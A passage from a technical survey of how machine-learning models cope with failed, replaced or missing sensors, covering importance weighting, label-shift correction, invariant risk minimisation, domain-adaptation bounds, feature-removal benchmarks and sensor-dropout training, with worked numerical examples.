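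because p_source(x) cancels. The left side is a weighted average over the source, which the training data can estimate, and the right side is the loss in deployment. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed fitting models with these weights.

The equation holds under two conditions. First, ℓ(x) must be the same in source and target, which is true under covariate shift. Second, p_source(x) must be above zero wherever p_target(x) is, because otherwise the weight requires a division by zero.

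Zhou and colleagues showed that a change in the rate of flagged, random gaps is a covariate shift. If a smoke sensor's record has such gaps in 10 per cent of training rows and 50 per cent of deployment rows, each flagged training row gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each complete training row gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few rows now dominate. If every row's loss has variance s², the weighted average Σwℓ/Σw has variance s²·Σw²/(Σw)², while the plain average of n rows has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*,

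n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²

With 1,000 training rows, 100 of them flagged, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 2,778, so the weighted data are worth 360 rows.

The effective sample size after reweighting falls rapidly as the shift grows. If a normally distributed reading keeps its spread but its mean moves by δ standard deviations, the effective size of a large sample is its original size multiplied by exp(−δ²). For 10,000 rows, a shift of one standard deviation leaves an effective sample of 3,679, a shift of two leaves 183, and a shift of three leaves about one. When several independent sensors shift, these factors multiply, so four sensors that each shift by one standard deviation also leave an effective sample of 183.

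The operator also has to estimate the weights. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) call it naive to estimate the source and target densities separately and then divide. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell source rows from target rows, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a row an 80 per cent probability of coming from the target, the row's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

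Even under covariate shift, a model needs no weights if it is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives p(y|x) exactly. Those parameters maximize the expected log-likelihood at every x, so they also maximize its average over any distribution of x. Tian (2024) gives this proof in *Lecture 3* and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira.

Weighting helps when a model is too simple to fit the true relationship. Suppose Y = X², and X has mean 0 and variance 1 in the source data. The best straight line for the source data is Y = 1. If the mean of X moves to 1, that line has a mean squared error of 7, while weighted training finds the line Y = 2X, which has an error of 2. A model with a squared term has no error before or after the shift. The same pattern holds for flagged gaps. Weighting helps a model that uses one linear formula throughout, but a model that switches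 to a different formula when a flag appears does better without weights.

### Why weights cannot repair a failed sensor

A permanent sensor failure violates the coverage condition. Suppose the software fills the failed sensor's column with its training average. Every row in deployment then contains exactly that number, which a continuous reading almost never equals. The target distribution therefore lies entirely where the source distribution has zero probability, so the weights are undefined there and every training row gets a weight of zero.

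Rounding makes the weights computable but not useful. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and are rounded to a tenth of a degree, about 0.4 per cent of the training rows contain the average by coincidence. Weighting keeps only those rows, where the average is a real measurement rather than a filled-in value.

If the column is dropped instead, and the failure had nothing to do with the weather, the surviving sensors' readings are distributed as before, so every weight is 1 and weighted training is identical to ordinary training. Refitting on the surviving columns recovers the avoidable loss with or without weights. The weights become useful only if something else changes too, such as a drought that shifts the surviving sensors' readings.

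Weights cannot correct the offset of a recalibrated thermometer either, although its old and new readings overlap and the weights look reasonable.

### Why weights fade in large neural networks

Weights influence where a simple model makes its unavoidable errors, but a large neural network can fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by factors down to 1/256. Early in training, the factor changed the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, they found no clear relation between the factor and that share. Giving 5 per cent of the training images the wrong label made little difference to this result.

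Networks with different weights also came to label the same images alike. On average, 82 per cent of them agreed on a test image, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

The effect of the weights fades slowly, which limits the practical importance of the fading. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Three or four epochs are typical for such a task, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights may therefore still have an effect if training stops at the usual point.

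L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of reweighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on a setting unrelated to the shift, which is awkward for practitioners. Removing examples from one class, instead of giving them less weight, did change the predictions.

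Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, use a linear classifier to explain why the effect of importance weights fades during training. An example's margin, z, is positive when the example lies on the correct side of the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls roughly like exp(−z). Once every example is on the correct side, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the parameters, and the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples. Giving one example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and because the copies all lie in one place, the final boundary doesn't move. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

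Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading effect to the exponential tail of the loss, and replace it with one that falls like 1/z^α. The resulting boundary minimises Σ w_i/z_i^α, so the weights still affect it at the end of training. On image data, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 per cent in test accuracy. In the label-shift setting they analysed, the best weights were the cubes of the usual ratios, so a class outnumbered five to one got a weight of 125.

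Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They study a broad class of methods that repeatedly reweight the training examples, and prove that large networks trained this way end up close to networks trained without weights. They also show that regularisation does not help if it is too weak to affect training accuracy much. A penalty like Byrd and Lipton's would therefore help only if it were strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how the weights can still matter when training stops after finitely many steps, through the margin and the balance between source and target.

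None of Byrd and Lipton's experiments used sensor data or tested regression. The same problem can arise in regression, because a model that fits every training point exactly has zero loss under any weights. But a well-tuned model trained on noisy sensor readings usually does not fit every point exactly, so the weights keep some of their effect.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Label-shift correction adjusts a classifier for changes in how common each outcome is. For example, a model might use recordings from an acoustic sensor on a water main to estimate the probability of a leak. In the training data, 1 per cent of the recordings came from leaking pipes. Now 5 per cent do, but leaks sound the same as before.

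Bayes' rule then gives the correction without retraining. Each outcome's weight is the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, here 0.05/0.01 = 5 for a leak and 0.95/0.99 = 0.96 for no leak. If the model gives a leak probability of p, the corrected probability is

5p / (5p + 0.96·(1 − p))

A recording that the old model scored at 50 per cent now has a leak probability of about 84 per cent.

The new base rate is usually unknown. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's own predictions. Suppose that on held-out training data the model raised an alarm for 90 per cent of the leaks and for 5 per cent of the sound pipes. If a share q of the pipes now leak, the share of recordings with an alarm is

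0.90·q + 0.05·(1 − q)

The operator observes an alarm rate of 9.25 per cent, and solving for q gives a leak rate of 5 per cent. Counting alarms directly would have put the leak rate at almost twice its true value.

With more than two outcomes, the same calculation uses a *confusion matrix* C, whose entries are the probabilities in the source of each pair of prediction and true outcome. Let μ be the list of how often each prediction occurs in the target. The weights are then

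w = C⁻¹ μ

Lipton and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the true weights as data accumulate if the shift is a label shift, every outcome in the target also occurs in the source, and C is invertible. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated. For the leak detector, invertibility only requires that leaks and sound pipes trigger alarms at different rates.

The quality of the model affects how much data the estimate needs. If the alarm rates are known exactly and the operator has 1,000 independent recordings from the target, alarm rates of 90 and 5 per cent give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points at a leak rate of 5 per cent. With alarm rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the standard error would be about 13 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. In the error bound of Lipton and colleagues, the squared error of the weights grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest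 eigenvalue of C. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest outcome in training, so the guarantee is weak when leaks are rare, even if the model makes no errors.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, which makes them more stable when data are scarce. The other starts from the old base rate, corrects every predicted probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This second method treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so its estimate can be wrong if the model is badly calibrated.

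### What a replaced sensor does to the correction

The confusion matrix carries over to the target if p(x|y) has not changed, because the prediction depends on the outcome only through the inputs. The alarm rates for leaks and for sound pipes then stay the same. Replacing a sensor changes p(x|y), so this argument no longer holds.

Suppose technicians install a more sensitive microphone while the leak rate stays at 1 per cent. The model now raises an alarm for 95 per cent of leaks and 12 per cent of intact pipes, so 12.8 per cent of recordings trigger one. The formula still uses the old alarm rates, so it attributes all the extra alarms to more leaks and gives a leak rate of 9.2 per cent. The correction then raises a score of 50 per cent to 91 per cent. The result looks plausible, and nothing warns the operator that it is wrong.

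A less sensitive microphone can make the estimated leak rate negative, which is obviously wrong. If it triggers alarms for 70 per cent of leaks and 2 per cent of intact pipes, the estimate is −2.7 per cent. Software might clip this to zero, which would hide the only sign of the error.

Measuring the alarm rates again with the sensitive microphone would correct the base-rate estimate, and the formula would then return 1 per cent. But this requires recordings from the new microphone of confirmed leaks and confirmed intact pipes, which label-shift correction was supposed to make unnecessary. The individual scores would also need recalibration, because a recording that scores 50 per cent with the new microphone would not necessarily have a 50 per cent chance of being a leak, even at the old base rate.

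### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant learning uses training data from several *environments*, such as seasons, sites or the periods between calibrations, and keeps only the relations between inputs and outcome that hold in all of them.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, base this idea on causation. If a set of inputs contains exactly the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y given those inputs stays the same when something disturbs any variable except Y itself. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, tests every subset of the inputs to see whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment. It returns the inputs common to all the subsets that pass. Under the method's assumptions, these are direct causes of Y with high probability. The number of subsets doubles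 with each added input, so 20 sensors require more than a million tests.

Sensors fit this scheme badly, because a sensor's reading is usually an effect of what the model predicts. Let Y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let sensors A and B each read Y plus independent noise. A's noise has a variance of 1 throughout training. B's noise has a variance of 0.5 in one half of the data and 1.5 in the other, so its average is also 1. The regression on A alone passes the test. The regressions on B alone and on both sensors fail, because their coefficients differ between the halves. The regression on no sensors also passes, because the distribution of Y is the same in both halves. The method returns only the sensors shared by every passing subset, so it returns neither A nor B. This result is correct about causes, but it gives the operator no prediction.

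### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn the idea into a training objective. A function Φ first converts the inputs into a representation, and a second function w makes the prediction from it. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(·∘Φ) in every environment e

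The condition requires that nobody could improve on w by refitting it in one environment alone. Checking this exactly is difficult, so the practical version fixes the last step at multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if slightly scaling the prediction up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A larger λ enforces invariance more strictly.

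An example from the paper shows how much this can reduce accuracy. X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while X₂ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. The regression on X₁ alone is invariant because its coefficient is 1 in both environments, but its mean squared errors are 10 and 20. A regression on both inputs puts more than 90 per cent of its weight on X₂ and has an error below 1 in each environment. Dropping X₂ is worthwhile only if its relationship to Y may later change drastically. Arjovsky and colleagues want a low loss in the worst environment that could occur, including one in which X₂ is stuck at a million.

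For sensors A and B, the solution takes only a little algebra. Write the prediction as aA + bB, and let s be the variance of B's noise. The slope is zero when

a² + s·b² = (a + b)(1 − a − b)

This can hold for both s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 only if b = 0. Then a is either 1/2 or 0, and with a = 0 the model ignores both sensors. Of these two solutions, the prediction A/2 has the lower loss. Ordinary training on the pooled data instead gives (A + B)/3.

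The table gives the mean squared errors of both models when the noise in every working sensor has variance 1. A failed sensor outputs only noise, also of variance 1 and unrelated to Y.

| Situation | Both sensors, (A + B)/3 | A alone, A/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors work | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B fails | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A fails | 0.67 | 1.25 |

If A fails, the invariant model does worse than always predicting the average of Y, which has an error of 1. Invariance protects against the kind of change that occurred in training, here a change in B. It does not protect against the failure of A, which was stable in training, and it makes the model depend entirely on A. Past stability may also be a poor guide to future stability. A sensor installed on the first day and never touched will look more stable than one that technicians replaced twice during training, but it may be the next to fail.

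Even when B is the only sensor that can fail, dropping it lowers the average error only if B is out of order more than half the time. Below that rate, the average error of (A + B)/3 is less than the 0.50 that results from dropping B. An operator who cares more about the worst case than the average might still drop B.

### How many environments invariance needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examine when the objective finds the stable features. They consider a binary outcome with stable features, whose relation to it never changes, and unstable features, whose relation to it differs between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the best solution uses only the stable ones if and only if there are more environments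 than unstable features. With too few environments, a model can rely on unstable features, satisfy the invariance condition and have a lower training loss than the truly invariant model. In some cases, even a model that uses *only* unstable features can have a lower training loss than the truly invariant one.

Two environments were enough in the A/B example, which had one unstable sensor. They are not enough with a second unstable sensor, C, if the noise variances of B and C are 0.5 and 1.5 in one environment and 1.5 and 0.5 in the other. The prediction (A + B + C)/4 then has an error of 0.25 in both environments, and no rescaling improves it in either. It therefore satisfies the condition of invariant risk minimisation exactly, although it uses both unstable sensors, and the method gives the same model as ordinary training. If B and C both begin to output pure noise of variance 1, the error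 of this model rises to 0.75, compared with 0.50 for A/2. By the count of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a network with 50 unstable sensors would need at least 51 environments that differ in suitable ways.

Their result for non-linear models is more pessimistic. They construct a model that ignores the unstable features close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Almost all the training data lie close to those environments, so the model's behaviour elsewhere barely affects the penalty. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, the model behaves like an ordinary one on nearly every input. If the unstable relations reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

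This proves that such a model exists and would score well on the objective. Because the construction is deliberately artificial, it does not prove that training would find such a model, but it does remove the guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several related objectives. They also point out that if the training environments cover everything that may happen later, ordinary training could be expected to work as well.

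### A bound on the error after a change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error of any classifier h without assuming a particular kind of shift. Let ε be the share of wrong answers and H the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Apart from a term that shrinks as readings accumulate, the bound is

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½·d + λ

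The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach.

The proof compares h with the classifier h\* that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ½·d higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

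In this example, a flow meter is fitted to a pipe in which water runs both ways. All flows between −10 and 10 litres per second are equally common, and the model must predict whether the flow is positive. H contains every rule of the form "the reading is above t", and training finds t = 0, which makes no errors. The table shows four things that may happen next.

| Change | Source error | ½·d | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
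|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meter reads 2 too high | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A technician remounts it backwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It fails and software writes 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| It fails and the operator drops the column | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Filling missing readings with a constant 0 pushes the divergence to its maximum, because two rules with thresholds just below and just above 0 disagree on every filled reading and on almost no genuine one. The bound then exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative. Dropping the column removes the divergence, but the lost information raises the source error and λ.

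The main risk from an altered sensor is a larger λ. Ben-David and colleagues estimate d from readings alone by training a classifier to tell source readings from target readings; the more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. But λ depends on outcomes in the target. The backwards meter is the extreme case, because its readings have exactly the same distribution as before but every prediction is wrong. A method that only matches the distributions of source and target readings would leave these errors uncorrected.

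Ben-David and colleagues also cover the case where a few outcomes from the target are available. They train on a weighted sum of the target error (weight α) and the source error (weight 1 − α), and show that this sum differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½·d + λ). For the meter that reads 2 too high, ½·d + λ is 0.2, so old data can still help while new outcomes are scarce. For the backwards meter it is 1, and training on the old data without correcting them only makes predictions worse.

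## Experiments that remove sensors from trained models

In a removal experiment, researchers train a model on complete data, hide some of its inputs at test time and measure how far accuracy falls. Such experiments show the effect on trees and neural networks, which are too complicated for the formulas in the two-counter example.

### Twelve tables with missing columns

In the benchmark TabFSBench, Cheng and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 models and 12 public tables. On four tables, the models predict a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a bank customer is a good credit risk. On another four they choose among several classes, such as penguin species, and on the remaining four they predict a number, such as hourly bike rentals. The tables have between 150 and about 84,000 rows, and few come from sensors. The models are three kinds of boosted trees, 18 neural networks, the general language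 model Llama3-8B, and two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict.

Cheng and colleagues first removed single columns, then growing sets of columns. They built up these sets by removing the most relevant columns first, the least relevant first, or columns in random order. They measured relevance by each column's correlation with the outcome. In every test row, they replaced the value in a removed numerical column with that column's training mean, and the value in a removed categorical column with its most frequent value.

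The table gives results for nine of the models on the yes-or-no tasks. Each fall in accuracy is a percentage of the same model's accuracy with all features, so a fall of 7.6 per cent from 85 per cent is a loss of 6.5 percentage points. The ranks are out of 24.

| Model | Type | Rank, all features | Fall, 20% of features gone | Fall, 60% gone | Rank, 60% gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | Network that compares a row with similar training rows | 1 | 16.1% | 30.1% | 24 |
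| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 2 | 3.5% | 15.5% | 5 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 3 | 7.6% | 26.1% | 23 |
| Llama3-8B | General language model | 6 | 4.5% | 17.6% | 13 |
| SAINT | Network with attention | 8 | 1.6% | 7.2% | 2 |
| TabLLM | Language model for tables | 9 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3 |
| MLP | Plain neural network | 13 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 6 |
| UniPredict | Language model for tables | 15 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 1 |
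| NODE | Network built like decision trees | 22 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 16 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tree-based models are particularly vulnerable. XGBoost fits that description, but CatBoost, which is also tree-based, still ranks fifth after losing 60 per cent of its features.

Filling missing columns with a constant, here each column's average, can badly mislead tree models, as it did XGBoost on the credit table. As the 20 columns were replaced in order of relevance, accuracy fell from 75.0 per cent to 64.5 per cent after one column and 44.8 per cent after six, but was back at 72.3 per cent after all 20. XGBoost was therefore less accurate with six averages and fourteen real values than with no real values at all, much as mean fill made the single-split tree in the two-counter example worse than a constant guess.

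### Robust models and weak models

A small fall in accuracy can mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. On the credit table, five of the neural networks score 69.5 per cent with all 20 features and 69.5 per cent with none. One of them, DANets, has an AUROC of 0.486 on complete data, slightly worse than ranking the customers at random. Another, SAINT, has an AUROC of 0.732, so it does separate good risks from bad ones, although its accuracy does not show this.

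For an operator, the error during an outage matters more than the percentage by which it grew, and the two measures can rank models differently. This is clearest in the datasets with numerical outcomes. With 60 per cent of features removed, CatBoost's error grows by 92 per cent and that of DANets by 0.4 per cent, yet CatBoost is still the best of the 20 models that can do these tasks and DANets is the second worst. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that NODE, DANets and TabTransformer appear robust because they perform poorly on complete data.

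They also report that models which do well on complete data tend to do well after losing features. This holds for numerical outcomes, where the rank correlation between performance with all features and performance with 60 per cent removed is 0.93, calculated from the models' average ranks. On yes-or-no tasks, the correlation is 0.60 with 20 per cent of features removed and about zero with 60 per cent removed. Choosing the most accurate model is therefore a reasonable precaution against small losses, but on some tasks it does not protect against large ones.

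TabLLM and UniPredict perform best on the classification tasks when many features are missing. They use column names as well as numbers, and their training text may have included these well-known tables or descriptions of them, an advantage they would not have on data from a private sensor network.

### Relevance, refitting and the choice of fill

Across all twelve tables, Cheng and colleagues find a correlation of 0.74 between the summed relevance of the lost features and the damage to performance. Part of this correlation arises because losing more features raises the sum and usually the damage, so the two would rise together even if relevance were a poor guide to individual features. The sum also ignores redundancy between features.

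Removing one column at a time avoids the first problem, and the relevant columns again matter most. On a table with eleven columns, CatBoost's accuracy stays between 84 and 88 per cent when any one of the ten less relevant columns is missing, but drops to 66 per cent without the most relevant one. The neural network TabPFN still reaches 82 per cent without that column, so the effect of losing a sensor depends partly on the model.

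To find out what a better treatment could achieve, Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the data without the removed sensors. These models did consistently better than the frozen models given mean values in place of the missing readings, so some of the measured loss was avoidable. But the paper shows this gap only in a chart, and its tables of falling accuracy don't separate avoidable from unavoidable loss.

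The way missing features were handled made a large difference to some models. With half the features removed, the plain neural network averaged 80.3 per cent accuracy with mean fill and 63.9 per cent with zeros, its default. XGBoost scored 72.0 per cent with mean fill and 67.3 per cent with its built-in rule for missing values, which could not be learned from the training data because it had no gaps. Llama3-8B scored 72.0 per cent when the prompt left out the missing features and 67.7 per cent when it included their averages. A language model can accept a shorter list of inputs, so filling a gap with an average only adds a false reading.

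The results of a further experiment, which used tools that generate substitute columns automatically, need more caution. With all features removed, two of these tools raise CatBoost's accuracy from 46 to 83 per cent and TabPFN's from 52 to about 86 per cent. A model without inputs has to give every row the same answer, so with two classes of similar size it is right about half the time. The higher accuracy means that information from the removed columns must somehow have reached the generated ones.

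The same doubt applies to the results on Nomao, a table of 118 columns about business listings. There the boosted-tree model appears to lose far less than the language model. With 60 per cent of columns removed, CatBoost falls from 97.0 to 96.0 per cent, while TabLLM falls from 95.9 to 61.6. This reversal is plausible because wide tables, like dense sensor networks, have many overlapping columns. But LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, still scores 89.0 per cent with every column supposedly removed, while several neural networks fall to 71.3. Some columns probably remained in use, so the trees' advantage may be smaller than it appears.

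Because TabFSBench covers only removals, it cannot show how much accuracy a frozen model forgoes when a useful new sensor arrives.

### How a dead detector spoils forecasts for healthy ones

Each row in these tables has one outcome, but a traffic network needs a forecast for every detector. Many models improve each forecast by using the readings from all detectors. In such a *coupled forecaster*, a failed detector also affects the forecasts for working detectors.

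*Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* traces this effect in a coupled forecaster called SOFTS. SOFTS first turns each detector's last 96 readings (eight hours of traffic) into an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers. It then pools all the embeddings into one summary of the network, attaches this summary to each detector's embedding, and calculates the forecast from both.

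When a detector stops reporting, the software fills its eight hours with the training average, and SOFTS embeds that flat line as if it were traffic. With φ for the embedding step and π for the pooling step, the summary becomes

s = π( φ(readings of live detectors), φ(filled values of dead detectors) )

and every detector receives it. Imagine, for simplicity, that an embedding were a single number for how busy the road is, and that pooling took a plain average. In the rush hour, four detectors might each have the value 2, which gives a summary of 2. If two of them die and the fill sets them to 0, the summary drops to 1. The other two still measure heavy traffic, but their forecasts now rest on a network that looks half as busy as it is.

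To isolate the effect of failed detectors on forecasts for working ones, the experiment randomly divides each network into two halves. Detectors fail in only one half, and the researchers measure errors only in the other, where every detector keeps its own readings. They compare coupled models with PatchTST, an uncoupled model that forecasts each detector from its own history and so is unaffected by failures elsewhere. The advantage of coupling is the percentage by which a coupled model's mean squared error is lower than PatchTST's.

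The table below shows this advantage for forecasts of the next four hours on three networks of highway detectors in California. The last two columns are for SOFTS with the paper's remedy.

| Network | Detectors | SOFTS, all working | SOFTS, half dark | With completion, all working | With completion, half dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 42.9% | −7.4% | 43.1% | 42.0% |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 62.8% | 35.8% | 64.0% | 63.6% |
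| PEMS08 | 170 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 40.2% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, the error of SOFTS rises by 88 per cent and the coupled model becomes less accurate than the uncoupled one, but only in a very large outage. With 40 per cent of all detectors offline, coupling still gives an 8.6 per cent advantage on that network, and on the other two it helps even with half the detectors offline.

### Predicting the missing embedding

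The remedy, *Latent Channel Completion*, predicts the embedding that the eight missing hours of traffic would have produced and substitutes it for the false one before pooling. It does not try to reconstruct the raw readings, because pooling never uses them.

During training, the method hides each detector with a probability of 0.3 and puts a learned marker in place of its embedding. An additional block of the network then predicts the hidden embeddings from the visible ones. Because the detectors were in fact working, the real embeddings are available for comparison. Training minimises

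forecast error with real embeddings + forecast error with completed embeddings + 0.1 · completion error

where the completion error is the squared distance between predicted and real embeddings. In that last term, training treats the real embeddings as fixed targets. Otherwise the model could make the task trivial by giving every detector the same uninformative embedding. The first term keeps the model accurate when nothing has failed. Without it, the forecasting layers would never meet a complete network in training.

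In deployment, the monitoring system supplies a list of dead detectors, and the model replaces only the embeddings of those detectors. If the list is empty, the model skips the completion step.

This preserves nearly all of the advantage when half the detectors in PEMS03 or PEMS04 are removed. On PEMS08, the advantage grows from 40.2 to 49.0 per cent, which means that removing half the detectors reduced the error by about 15 per cent. This is odd, because a well-fitted model should not forecast better with less information. Perhaps the model made poor use of those detectors when they were available.

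Reconstructing the missing readings by ridge regression is simpler and also works well. The paper's percentages imply that SOFTS with this repair keeps an advantage of about 34 per cent on PEMS03 and 49 per cent on PEMS04 when half the sensors are missing. Completion lowers the remaining error by a further 13.9 per cent on PEMS03 and 28.6 per cent on PEMS04.

The paper attributes this further gain to working with embeddings instead of readings. But the completion model was trained to forecast from completed embeddings, whereas the SOFTS model given the ridge reconstructions had been trained only on real readings. Training a SOFTS model on reconstructed readings might close part of the gap.

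Another experiment separated the effect of the completion step from that of masked training by withholding the list of dead detectors from the trained completion model, so that it fell back on mean fill. With half the detectors dead, this raised the model's error by 33.4 per cent on PEMS03, 37.6 per cent on PEMS04 and 31.1 per cent on PEMS08. Masked training alone is clearly not enough, though it does seem to help. On PEMS03, these figures imply an advantage of about 23 per cent for the model without its completion step, compared with −7.4 per cent for ordinary SOFTS.

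Coupling brought little gain on two other networks. With every sensor working, the gain was 4.4 per cent on a network of electricity meters and 0.7 per cent on a set of road-occupancy sensors. With half the sensors dark and completion applied, the gains were 4.3 and 1.5 per cent. The paper suggests that operators fit a coupled and an uncoupled model to complete data before any sensor fails, and use the uncoupled one if their errors are similar. The advice is sensible, but five networks, three of them from the same family, are weak evidence for a general rule.

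The results hardly depend on how many detectors are hidden during training. On PEMS03, changing the masking probability to 0.1 or 0.5 moves the advantage by less than 1.1 percentage points. Completion also helps with shorter-range forecasts. For the next hour, an outage reduces the coupling advantage from 11.7 per cent to −8.6 per cent without completion, but only to 9.9 per cent with it.

The method is less suited to short gaps, because it does not use what the detector recorded before it failed. Completion has 47.0 per cent less error than carrying the last reading forward when a detector has recorded nothing for the whole eight hours, but only 9.4 per cent less when just the last two hours are missing.

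These figures are averages over two training runs, which is enough to establish the reversal on PEMS03 but not differences of a point or two. The method also needs a correct list of failed detectors. It does not protect against a detector that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings, and it would overwrite the readings of any healthy detector listed as failed.

### Training with sensors missing

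*Sensor dropout* prepares a model for failures by hiding whole sensors at random during training, so the model has to learn to predict from different subsets of its inputs. Most of the recent tests use wearable devices, which lose sensors when a battery runs out or someone takes off a watch.

Mohammadpour and Shaeri (2026), in *HeteroWear*, trained a model to recognise activities such as walking and cycling from sensors on the wrist, chest and other parts of the body. Their dropout, which imitates the way such devices fail, removes all sensors of a given type with a probability of 25 per cent, all sensors at a given place on the body with a probability of 25 per cent, and each remaining sensor with a probability of 20 per cent. Any given sensor is therefore present in only about 45 per cent of the training examples. The model leaves missing sensors out of the calculation and does not fill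 in values for them.

This model kept 73.8 per cent of its full performance when half the channels were missing at test time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the same architecture without dropout or pretraining. Pretraining on eight data sets could account for some of the difference, but Mohammadpour and Shaeri removed parts of the method one at a time and found that dropout contributed most to its robustness.

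The gain was larger in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), which tests event detection with eight channels. Training with dropout raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.982 when four channels were removed, but only from 0.543 to 0.586, barely above chance, when seven were removed. Dropout can teach a model to use the remaining channels, but one channel evidently held too little information for this task. The model trained without dropout depended on particular channels, which explains why losing four of the eight reduced its performance so much.

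The paper finds no loss of performance on complete data, where both models have an AUROC of 1.000, but a task on which both models are perfect cannot show a small loss.

Accuracy depends on which data are missing as well as how much. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) compares several patterns of missing data on one data set of daily activities. It scores models by macro-F1, a measure of correct recognition that gives each activity equal weight. A Transformer, a widely used type of neural network, lost 1.6 points when scattered readings were missing and 2.2 points when whole blocks of time were missing. It lost 5.6 points when a whole device failed, 7.4 when a whole type of sensor failed, and 8.3 when one axis of the motion sensors failed.

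When gaps are scattered, a model can infer the missing readings from neighbouring ones, but when a whole group fails, the most similar sensors are lost too. All the models in this comparison were trained on simulated gaps of the same kinds, so this training alone did not fully protect them. Two models designed for incomplete time series, GRU-D and BRITS, averaged 87.4 and 87.9 points across the different failures, against 80.7 for the Transformer. The paper's own model, which accounts for how sensors are grouped, did best under every failure pattern.

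*LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model for wearable sensor data that learns from real gaps as well as artificial ones. The training data were 1.6 million day-long recordings from five sensors. Every recording had gaps, and on average 49 per cent of the data were missing. Earlier models were trained either on recordings shorter than a minute, which are more often complete, or on recordings whose gaps had already been filled.

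LSM-2 handles real gaps in a recording the same way as parts hidden on purpose during training. It leaves both out when it computes its summary of the day, then predicts the missing values. Training counts only the errors on the hidden parts, because the true values in the real gaps are unknown. Three kinds of data are hidden: scattered pieces, all sensors for a period (as if the wearer had taken the device off), and some sensors for the whole day.

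Xu and colleagues then removed particular sensors or times of day from the test data. They report that LSM-2 lost much less accuracy than an earlier model trained on recordings whose gaps had been filled in. The losses LSM-2 did have made medical sense. For example, signals recorded at night mattered for predicting high blood pressure. A model should lose accuracy when such signals disappear, because otherwise it probably never used them.

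### Whether to train on the surviving sensors alone

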